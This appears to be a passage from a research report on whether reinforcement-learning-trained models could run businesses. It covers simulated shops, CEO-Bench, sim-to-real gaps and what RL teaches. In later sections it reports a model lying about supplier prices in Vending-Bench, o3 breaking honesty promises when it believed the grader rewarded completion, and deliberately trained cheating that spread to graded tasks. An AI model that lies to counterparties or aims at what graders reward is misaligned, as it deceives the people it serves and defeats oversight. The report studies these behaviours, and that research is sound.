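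Training directly on long chains fails because the model almost never succeeds, so RL has almost nothing to learn from. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Using a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues proved that training in stages avoids this problem. If the model being trained masters each length before moving to the next, it succeeds often enough to keep learning, and the number of attempts needed for each update grows only in proportion to the length.

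Training in stages also helped with other kinds of problem. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, compared with 6.9 percent after training on single problems. On logic puzzles it rose from 22.9 to 47.1 percent, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4 percent. Performance improved slightly on questions about long documents and fell slightly in geometry and on a puzzle based on cellular automata. All of these were written problems, like the ones in training.

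The bandit models handled longer tasks much better. They trained with 50 pulls and still did well with 300, but Chen and colleagues gave them an up-to-date summary of each machine's results before every pull, so the 300th decision required no more memory than the 50th. A model may cope with a long task if it is given good records and each decision is similar to the last, but it seems to have much more trouble when it has to keep track of its own results. Models may also generalize more easily to harder tasks than to new ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with RL did well on tasks of a different difficulty in the same environment, but improved less in environments they hadn't practised in.

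These experiments made tasks longer by adding steps. They didn't add waiting time or other people's decisions, which make a price rise so hard to judge after two years. A developer can chain five single problems together because each has a known answer, but can't build a two-year decision this way because nobody knows the correct result for each month.

### Decisions missing from the training

None of these studies trained a model to set prices, hire people or raise money. The closest to pricing was the game between two firms, where the players know all the payoffs in advance and the trained model did no better. The forecasting models predicted events that they couldn't influence, whereas an executive has to predict what will happen if the firm raises its prices, and then deal with the consequences.

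The studies also left out most of what managing people involves. The model at the computer shop handled customers, but it didn't have to persuade a colleague, judge whether a manager was hiding a problem, or decide which work to delegate. It also didn't set the company's goals. Its tasks came with instructions and a rubric, and it applied a refund policy that someone else had written. A chief executive would have to notice if the policy was losing customers and decide whether changing it was worth the cost.

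## Comparisons of simulated and real settings

Most of the models in the previous section were both trained and tested in simulations. A model that does well in a simulated shop can still do badly in a real one, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. The simulated customers may be easier to please, so the score overstates the model's ability. Or the model may have learned habits that work only in the simulation, so some of its training was wasted. A developer can correct an inflated score by testing with real customers, but fixing the second problem requires a better simulation or a different kind of training.

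To measure the gap between simulated and real settings, researchers have to run the same system on the same task in both. Roboticists do this routinely, and there are now a few good experiments on conversations with customers. Comparisons for running a business are much less closely matched.

### Why robots learn to walk more easily than to hammer

The newsletter Understanding AI explains the gap with two examples. Figure, a robot maker, trained simulated robots to walk, collecting what it described as years of experience in a few hours. The trained model then worked on a real robot without further adjustment. Researchers who tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail by trial and error in simulation had much less success. The floor is easy to simulate because it stays put whatever the robot does, but a hammer shifts in the hand, so the simulation must model all the forces and frictions accurately.

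RL makes small errors in a simulation more harmful, because it strengthens any behavior that scores well there. If the simulated handle has slightly more grip than a real one, the model may settle, over millions of attempts, on a fast, loose swing that works only with the extra grip.

One remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulation changes its own details from one attempt to the next. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random and deliberately unrealistic textures. It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The following year, Peng and colleagues varied the physics, including masses and friction, and a real robot arm could push a puck to a target after practising only in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, with a program that widened the range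 of variation as the hand improved. The real hand solved the cube about 60 percent of the time when this took 15 turns, and 20 percent of the time for the hardest scrambles. (A conventional program chose the turns.)

Randomisation helps partly because it makes the real world more likely to fall within the range the model was trained on. It also stops the model from relying on a single friction value. A network with some memory can do even better by estimating the friction from how the object moves and adjusting its grip. Defenders of wide training hope models will do the same on a larger scale, working out the rules of an unfamiliar business as they work in it.

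But a simulation can vary only what its designers thought to include. If the simulated handle never bends, training won't prepare the robot for a handle that does, however much the friction varies. Similarly, more training tasks didn't help the analyst in the section on theory, because none of them depended on customer loyalty.

Robots can still learn to handle objects in simulation. In 2026 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released MolmoBot, a robot model trained only in simulation, on a large and varied collection of rooms and objects. The model could pick up and move real objects it had never seen. Cups and drawers are fairly rigid, however. Understanding AI describes a rope, a balloon and a half-full glass of wine as harder to simulate, and the behaviour of people as harder still.

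### Real and simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced simulated customers with people and kept everything else the same. They used τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service test in Surge AI's experiments. In each of 165 tasks, a customer contacts an airline or an online shop, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. An AI agent must handle the request by following the company's policies and changing its records. Normally a language model plays the customer from written instructions. The researchers gave those instructions to 451 people, and also tried 31 models in the role. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout the main experiment.

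The people wrote very differently from the simulators. The table compares them with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A real customer might start by asking for help with a return and giving only a first name. A simulated customer often gives the full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. When things go wrong, real customers are more likely to complain, while simulated ones politely suggest trying something else.

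This makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable ones. The gap of up to 14 points comes from the customers, because the agent, tasks and scoring were the same. That gap is nearly twice the 7.4 points that Surge AI's model gained on simulated retail customers after training. The gain may well be genuine, but the test doesn't measure how much of it would remain with human customers.

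Tougher simulators aren't necessarily more realistic. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models couldn't follow complicated role-playing instructions. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike either. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to the human participants, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial, when the researchers gave a simulator a prompt based on the known differences between simulators and people, its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

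The scoring was a separate problem. τ-bench checks whether the company's records end up exactly as expected, but people judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some may have missed real mistakes, since customers can't see the company's records. Still, a model trained on this score would sometimes learn from a reward its customers disagreed with.

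The participants were also paid to act as passengers. They had less reason to lose patience than a real passenger stuck at an airport, so the gap with real customers could be larger.

### Practising with simulated users

Practice with simulated people may still be useful even if it comes with an inflated test score. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping the reward and training method the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another had learned to imitate real users from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and AI assistants.

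The researchers then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with two assistants side by side. Each person chose the better response at every turn. The table shows how often the trained assistants beat the original one, both with these people and on WildBench, where AI judges grade answers to recorded requests from real users.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench |
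|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model with varied personalities | | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

Training with the basic role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people did not clearly prefer the trained version to the original. A developer who tested the assistant only in simulation would have overestimated the benefit of the training.

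Giving the role-player varied personalities, such as an impatient one, is similar to domain randomisation. This helped, but learning from real messages helped more. Using a larger model as the role-player did not clearly improve results, whereas a larger model trained on real messages raised the WildBench win rate to 75 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

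The realistic simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and other open-ended work. In mathematics and coding it was too small to distinguish from chance, probably because success there depends less on the user. Most of a chief executive's work is open-ended. A developer could simulate suppliers, investors and staff in the same way, but would need records of how they behave. There are far fewer records of board meetings than of conversations with chatbots.

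### Simulated and real shops

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has run shops in both simulated and real settings. In its first simulation, models ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery schedules and rarely recovered. Running out of space in the model's input didn't seem to cause these failures.

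Later models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. The simulation now includes suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, about four times as much.

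Some models also make money in ways that might not work outside the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the simulated supplier matched the false price. A real wholesaler might know what its competitors charge, or stop dealing with a customer who lies. RL in this simulation could reward the lie every time it worked. However, Astra got a high score without ever lying.

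In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, consisting of a small fridge and some baskets, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model was good at finding suppliers but lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, the model announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

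In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. The shop used newer models and had better tools, including a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the model check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which it considers one of the most useful changes. Because so much changed at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

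The second phase also included an AI chief executive, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the executive. The executive and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

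The AI fared worse with more hostile users. When Wall Street Journal staff tested a vending machine with a starting balance of $1,000, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Andon Labs' next shop is open to everyone. In April 2026 the company gave an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month. After about five months, a little over $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much. The true loss is probably larger than the balance suggests, because Andon Labs has probably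 paid some of the costs separately. The balance and revenue imply total spending of about $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI would account for $57,500 of that, leaving almost nothing for wages and stock.

Luna handles many individual tasks adequately, such as drawing up shifts and answering requests for time off. But it charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in which one clerk said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

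Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund thinks Luna can do each of the basic tasks but may lack a strategic element needed to make a profit, according to *when an ai agent opens a new store*. If he is right, Luna has many of the component skills but can't yet combine them well.

### Why the shops aren't a matched comparison

It is tempting to conclude that models succeed in simulated shops and fail in real ones. The following table shows how much else differs.

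| Setting | Model | Customers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-6 Astra | A program | One simulated year | $500 became $15,515 |
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic staff | About a month | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Mostly Anthropic staff | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market | Claude | The public | About five months | $100,000 became about $60,000 |

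The model in the first real shop was far weaker than today's leaders in the simulation. The shop's customers were also unusual, because many were trying to make the model misbehave. In Vending-Bench 2, demand depends on things like price, season and weather, and customers don't make joke requests for items such as tungsten cubes.

The costs are very different too. The simulated machine pays $2 a day for its location, while Andon Market's rent is $90,000 a year, more than the $63,000 a skilled person might have at the end of a simulated year. An experienced shopkeeper might lose money at Andon Market as well, and there is no second shop with a human manager to compare it with. Andon Labs reports the cost of running the model separately from the simulated balance. For Astra it is about $810 a year, a small fraction of what Luna's owners have paid.

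For a matched test, researchers could vary the prices on a real vending machine for a few months, build a simulation from the sales records, and then have the same model run the real and simulated machines with the same tools, stock and fees. Any difference in profit would then be much better evidence of a sim-to-real gap.

### A start-up over 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton, is the closest simulation to a chief executive's job. A model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large clients and search 19 tables of company data. (Turing's collection of tasks at Cirrus Sleep has almost the same name but is unrelated.)

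The 26 groups of customers follow explicit rules. Each customer has a minimum quality they will accept at a given price, and subscribes if the product exceeds it. The model can't see these thresholds and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring in revenue weeks later, competitors raise customers' expectations, and the economy changes. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules instead of language models for most of the simulation, partly because a simulated supplier in a benchmark like Vending-Bench can be persuaded by unrealistic promises.

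They tested 16 models three times each. The table shows the best run for the leading models.

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 |
| Fixed set of rules | $15.8 million | |

Only the first three models ever finished with more than they started with. None beat the fixed rules, which keep prices constant and concentrate on a few groups of customers. But the researchers chose the settings for those rules by trying many combinations in the simulated business and keeping the best, while the models didn't get repeated attempts.

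The long horizon was only part of the difficulty. Every model tested lost money even when the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days. In another test, removing the competitor made the task much easier.

The scoring allows strategies that few owners would want. Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both still scored well above $1 million because the score counts only the cash on the last day. A real software company in that position would have money but almost no business left. Training on this score could teach a model to run down a company's business, even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones.

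CEO-Bench has no true counterpart in the real world. Andon Market is the longest-running candidate, but it won't have been open for 500 days until late summer 2027, and a gift shop is a very different business from the one in CEO-Bench. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses and sell to real customers online, comes closest in freedom of choice. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help.

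All 15 businesses lost money. Claude's made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, despite making no sales, having spent only about $65 per business on advertising.

This is weak evidence about whether the models could build a company. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, and such a short contest favors the model that spends least. In CEO-Bench too, it takes time to earn back the cost of attracting customers. To compare the two settings, Andon Labs would have to let the businesses run for many months, and the Princeton researchers would have to test the same models.

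### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

Among decision skills, forecasting has the best evidence from real settings. Live contests use events that haven't happened yet, so leaked answers can't inflate scores as they can for past events.

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest is open to both people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

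So leaked answers can't explain all of the models' success on past events. These contests don't measure transfer, though. The bots combine language models with their own methods for searching and averaging, and the results don't separate the effect of practicing on forecasting questions from general improvements in the models.

Forecasting also avoids the main difficulty of simulating a business, because a forecast normally doesn't change the event it predicts, much as a robot's steps don't change the floor. Past questions can therefore closely resemble future ones.

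### High scores and slow change in office work

In November 2026, Understanding AI argued that most white-collar work also has a sim-to-real gap. Programming and mathematics have small gaps, because a program or a proof follows the same precise rules in training as in use. Lawyers, architects and salespeople deal with other people and the wider world, which Understanding AI considers almost impossible to simulate. It therefore expects AI to transform those professions much more slowly than it has transformed programming.

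Its main evidence is that models now get much better scores on GDPval, while people in most of the occupations it covers still work much as they did before. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on tasks from many occupations, such as finding likely errors in a spreadsheet of purchase orders. Graders compare the results with a professional's work. The best model scored 47.6 percent when the benchmark came out, and the best now score more than 85 percent.

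The customer service experiments support part of the argument. Agents did worse with people than with most simulators, and practicing with a role-playing model didn't make them more helpful to real users. But practicing with a simulator trained on real messages did, so people can be simulated well enough for training, at least in chat. It is unknown how far this extends to other settings, such as a negotiation or a boardroom.

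One alternative explanation for the contrast is that GDPval leaves out much of the work. Each task supplies all the information the model needs and requires a single document. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a tougher benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Models have up to eight hours to work in a simulated workplace, and in one finance task they have to search about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12 percent of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

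The scores aren't on the same scale, since GDPval compares models with professionals and GDPx doesn't. But GDPx is also a simulation, so a gap between simulation and reality can't explain why models do badly on it. Models evidently still have trouble finding the right information and completing long assignments, and developers can build environments where they practise both. If scores on GDPx rise as quickly as those on GDPval did, but legal and financial work still changes little, Understanding AI's explanation will look much stronger.

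How practice tasks are scored may also matter. Unlike code, a legal strategy is hard to score even in a perfect simulation. Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time on a sample of GDPval tasks. Developers also began with mathematics and coding and turned to office work later, so some of the difference between professions may reflect how much practice their models have had in each.

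Jobs can also change slowly for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. A law firm has to decide who is responsible for a mistake, give the model access to confidential files and persuade clients to accept its work. Understanding AI notes that even programming, where it describes the gap as very small, hasn't had the mass unemployment many people expected. Something other than a sim-to-real gap must be slowing the effect on jobs there, and it could be doing the same in other professions.

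## Studies of what trained models have learned

A model that scores higher on a task it was not trained on may have gained a new skill, become more reliable at using an old one, or learned a habit that raises scores wherever there is a grader. Such a habit would be little help in running a company, where nobody grades the decisions. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem, reading their reasoning, and changing the information they have about the grader.

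### Skills that were already there

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 of every 100 attempts. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 63 percent for 100 attempts and over 99 percent for 500. If RL raises pass@1 from 1 to 60 percent, pass@500 barely changes. The model could already find the solution, and RL made it do so more reliably.

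RL can even lower pass@k when k is large. Suppose a test has two problems, and the model solves each in 1 percent of attempts. After RL, it solves one in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 1 to 40 percent, while pass@500 falls from 99 to 50 percent. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that earlier studies found this pattern in real models, possibly because training concentrates on fewer ways of reaching a right answer.

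*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. This fits how RL works, since it has to start from something the model already does occasionally. Training on many tasks might then mostly bring out skills the model learned from text, which would make it a poor way to teach skills the text didn't cover.

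A model can have a high pass@k without having the skill being tested. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 500 random guesses have about a 39 percent chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

Others replied that RL can add ability if it runs for long enough. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training on a varied set of tasks let a model solve problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Zeng and colleagues used a later model from this project in their puzzle experiment. Motwani and colleagues' results on chains of mathematics problems are also evidence that RL does more than sharpen existing abilities, since their trained model solved more of the long chains than the base model even when both had 128 attempts.

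Pass@1 matters most for an executive. A model that finds a good pricing decision in 1 of 100 attempts is useless to a firm that can't tell which one is good, so raising that to 60 would be a large improvement even if it added no new ability. The dispute still matters because, if RL mainly makes existing skills reliable, the skills a chief executive needs must already be in the base model.

### Combining operations

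A model might also gain ability by learning to combine skills it already has. For example, a model that can reverse a string of letters and can double each letter in a string may still fail when it has to do both, which would correctly turn "abc" into "ccbbaa". In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL can teach models to combine string operations in this way, and they describe the result as a new skill made from old ones.

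He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested whether practice on the separate operations is enough. Their tasks involved data structures, which programs use to store information. In a single-operation task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. In a combined task, it might have to do that, then delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of a model with 4 billion weights on single operations and another on sequences. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and were rewarded only for the right final answer.

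Training on single operations made the model better at those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both. The advantage of training on sequences was clear even when a sequence repeated one operation, grew when insertions and deletions were mixed, and was largest when the model had to follow several branches of a calculation and then merge the results. On those branching problems, every version of the model was almost perfect on single steps, but the version trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as the problems got longer. In a small trial with software functions, training on single calls likewise did little for requests that needed several.

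He and colleagues also derived a limit on how badly a model can do:

chance of failing a sequence ≤ C × (error rate on single operations)

C is larger when single-operation practice gives worse coverage of the situations that arise partway through a sequence. With perfect coverage, C equals the number of steps, so a 1 percent error rate allows failure on up to 20 percent of 20-step sequences. If one of those situations is ten times rarer in practice than in the sequences, C rises to 200 and the formula no longer limits the failure rate. Real models may do much better than this worst case, but the formula gives a reason for the asymmetry. For example, a model that has practised forecasting and negotiation separately has had no practice at bargaining with a supplier while its forecast of demand keeps changing.

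Practising sequences improved scores only modestly on tests that required something new, such as organising points in several dimensions, or reading a description of clinic appointments and working out which operations it called for. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result, because learning to combine operations doesn't teach a model an operation it lacks.

### A method that disappears on harder problems

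A model can also learn a good method and then fail to use it. In Pang and Wang's *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights is given the code of a function and one of its outputs, and must find two inputs that produce that output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 32 could come from 32, 37, 82 or 87. The model can derive these inputs one digit at a time, or guess whole inputs and check each one. Guessing is practical with two digits, but with six there are a million candidates.

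Pang and Wang trained the model with RL on 18 functions and tested it on 6 others. It appeared to have learned the method on new problems of the usual size, where it scored about 90 percent and derived its answers 85 percent of the time. They then made the problems harder in several ways. On the three harder sets that asked for longer outputs or used functions that change the length of the input, the model derived its answers less than half the time. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6 percent. In most of the failures, the model kept listing guesses until it ran out of room.

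The remedy was to mix in an equal number of problems with only one right answer. The added problems resembled the harder tests less than the original problems did, and they weren't clearly more difficult. Even so, the model derived its answers almost twice as often on the harder tests, and its accuracy rose substantially. Pang and Wang checked whether the extra variety or difficulty explained the improvement and concluded that neither was the main reason.

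Their explanation is that RL gives a step credit, on average, for how much it raises the chance of success. In the example with two digits, a blind guess is right 4 times in 100. If only one input were right, a blind guess would succeed 1 time in 100, while derivation would work as well as before. Fewer lucky guesses would earn a reward, so training would favour derivation more strongly. The researchers also got more derivation by reducing the maximum answer length and by adding restrictions, such as limits on which digits could come first.

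Deriving answers more often didn't always make the model more accurate. It derived most often when three quarters of the training problems had a single answer, but it was less accurate than when half did. It chose the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out, such as arithmetic errors, and it had had less practice at finding several answers.

The even mix also helped a little with ordinary mathematics. Across six tests, the original model averaged 35.1 percent, the model trained only on problems with several answers averaged 35.9 percent, and the mixed model averaged 39.8 percent. Most of the mixed model's lead comes from three contests with only 30 or 40 questions each, so the lead is weak evidence.

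These results show a limit of held-out tasks. Testing the model on six unfamiliar functions was a fair way to check whether it had memorised the other 18, but it did not reveal that the model would abandon its method on larger problems. That limit matters for a chief executive's problems, which would be longer and stranger than any practice task. The results also suggest that variety might help when the bad method fails on the added tasks, so adding a thousand tasks on which guessing works would not have discouraged guessing.

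### What varied training selects for

Some bad methods succeed on every training task. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, has been working with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a mathematical account of which traits spread during RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. *Physics of RL*, a separate analysis of a toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes models more likely to develop reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and aiming for that.

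A simplified calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose a habit appears in 10 percent of a model's attempts. Attempts with the habit succeed half the time, and the others succeed 40 percent of the time. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the habit's share becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.12

and it keeps growing in later rounds for as long as the advantage lasts.

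Suppose the developer can run 100,000 attempts, split evenly across the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A habit that helps everywhere can be reinforced in all 100,000 either way. Extra variety therefore weakens the local tricks and leaves the general habits as strong as before. This is the argument for wide training from earlier in the report, but it applies to bad general habits as well as good ones. Rereading the instructions helps with fixing a bug, planning a budget and negotiating, but so does working out what the tests, the rubric or the points table will reward.

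In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out rare. Plotted against the starting frequency on logarithmic scales, the variety needed is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor.

Biologists describe this kind of selection with the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait into a part that depends on how closely the trait correlates with success and a part that covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a model learning school mathematics through RL. It tracked three features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers. At first, one appeared more in correct answers, one more in wrong answers,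 and one equally in both. Each feature's early association with correct or wrong answers matched the direction in which it later changed, but not always the size of the change.

A trait can spread just by being associated with success, because RL strengthens everything in a successful attempt. But evidence that an equation tracks small features over 20 training steps does not show that training in thousands of environments would make a large model seek reward. The hypothesis also depends on how common and useful reward-seeking is compared with other general habits, such as planning, that training in varied environments would strengthen.

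### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor to be honest.

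The researchers used documents because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one long RL run that included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
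|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was still very honest when it believed honesty would score well. The model showed a similar trend in matters of programming taste, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, it sided with the grader more as RL went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

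These versions of o3 never went through the safety training that a released model gets, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. The experiment also followed a single run over time, so it doesn't show whether variety or more training was responsible. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project, and Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. Still, the result means that RL on checkable tasks doesn't always produce it.

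If a model has learned to predict how it will be graded, adding more tasks may not remove the habit. Pang and Wang could discourage guessing by choosing problems on which guesses fail. But Højmark and colleagues point out that no problem will work this way on a model that predicts its grader correctly, since it will score well on anything the developer adds.

### Where the habit stops

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic test of how far a habit of cheating spreads. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude in the most flawed environments they could find, where cheating was rewarded. The model then cheated in other graded tasks. On ordinary requests, it behaved no worse than the normal version and still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

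This is a kind of far transfer, because the habit of cheating carried over to any subject that came with a grader. It did not carry over to tasks without one, which is reassuring, but it would be less reassuring if planning or careful checking were limited in the same way. Astral Codex Ten argues that abilities must carry over to ordinary use, since developers would otherwise have no reason to pay for this training. That is surely true of coding, but there is little evidence either way for decisions that nobody grades.

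RL can spread good habits as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and admitting uncertainty to an otherwise standard mix, and the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviours such as deception and flattery. Training only on health conversations also improved results outside health. However, all 53 tests have graders, so some of the gains could have come from the model getting better at recognising what such tests reward.

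Low rates of cheating leave the same doubt, because a reward-seeking model that expected a penalty for cheating wouldn't cheat either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the models tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, one of the lowest. These rates are still a real improvement for anyone using the models.

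### A job with no grader

A model running the chair firm would have no test suite or rubric to anticipate. If it had learned to plan by working out what a good plan needs to achieve, it could do the same for the price rise. If it had instead learned to plan by predicting what a checker will look for, it would have to find a checker. The most likely candidates are the people who read its reports, such as the board and investors, who see quarterly figures long before they see whether customers have left. In CEO-Bench, two models finished with plenty of cash and no customers, because the score counted only cash. They may have been doing just what the benchmark required, and the score can't show whether they would have treated a real company differently.

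Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to find out. They would train two copies of a model on documents that differ only in whether people who grade business plans are described as liking bold expansion or caution. Both copies would then receive the chair firm's files and its owner's instruction to make the firm as valuable as possible over ten years, and each would recommend a price. Any consistent difference between the two prices would come from beliefs about grading.

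The researchers would also need to vary the facts about customers. One version of the files could show that past customers left after small price rises, and another that they hardly reacted. A model with good judgement should recommend quite different prices in the two cases, whichever documents it had read. A model skilled mainly at getting high scores would respond more to the documents than to the customers' behaviour, and one that recommended a 5 percent change every time would show neither skill. To test whether a price that follows the facts is also a good price, the researchers could try it in a simulated market whose rules the model hasn't practised on, and score the results several simulated years after the model's last decision.

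## Trials of transfer in people

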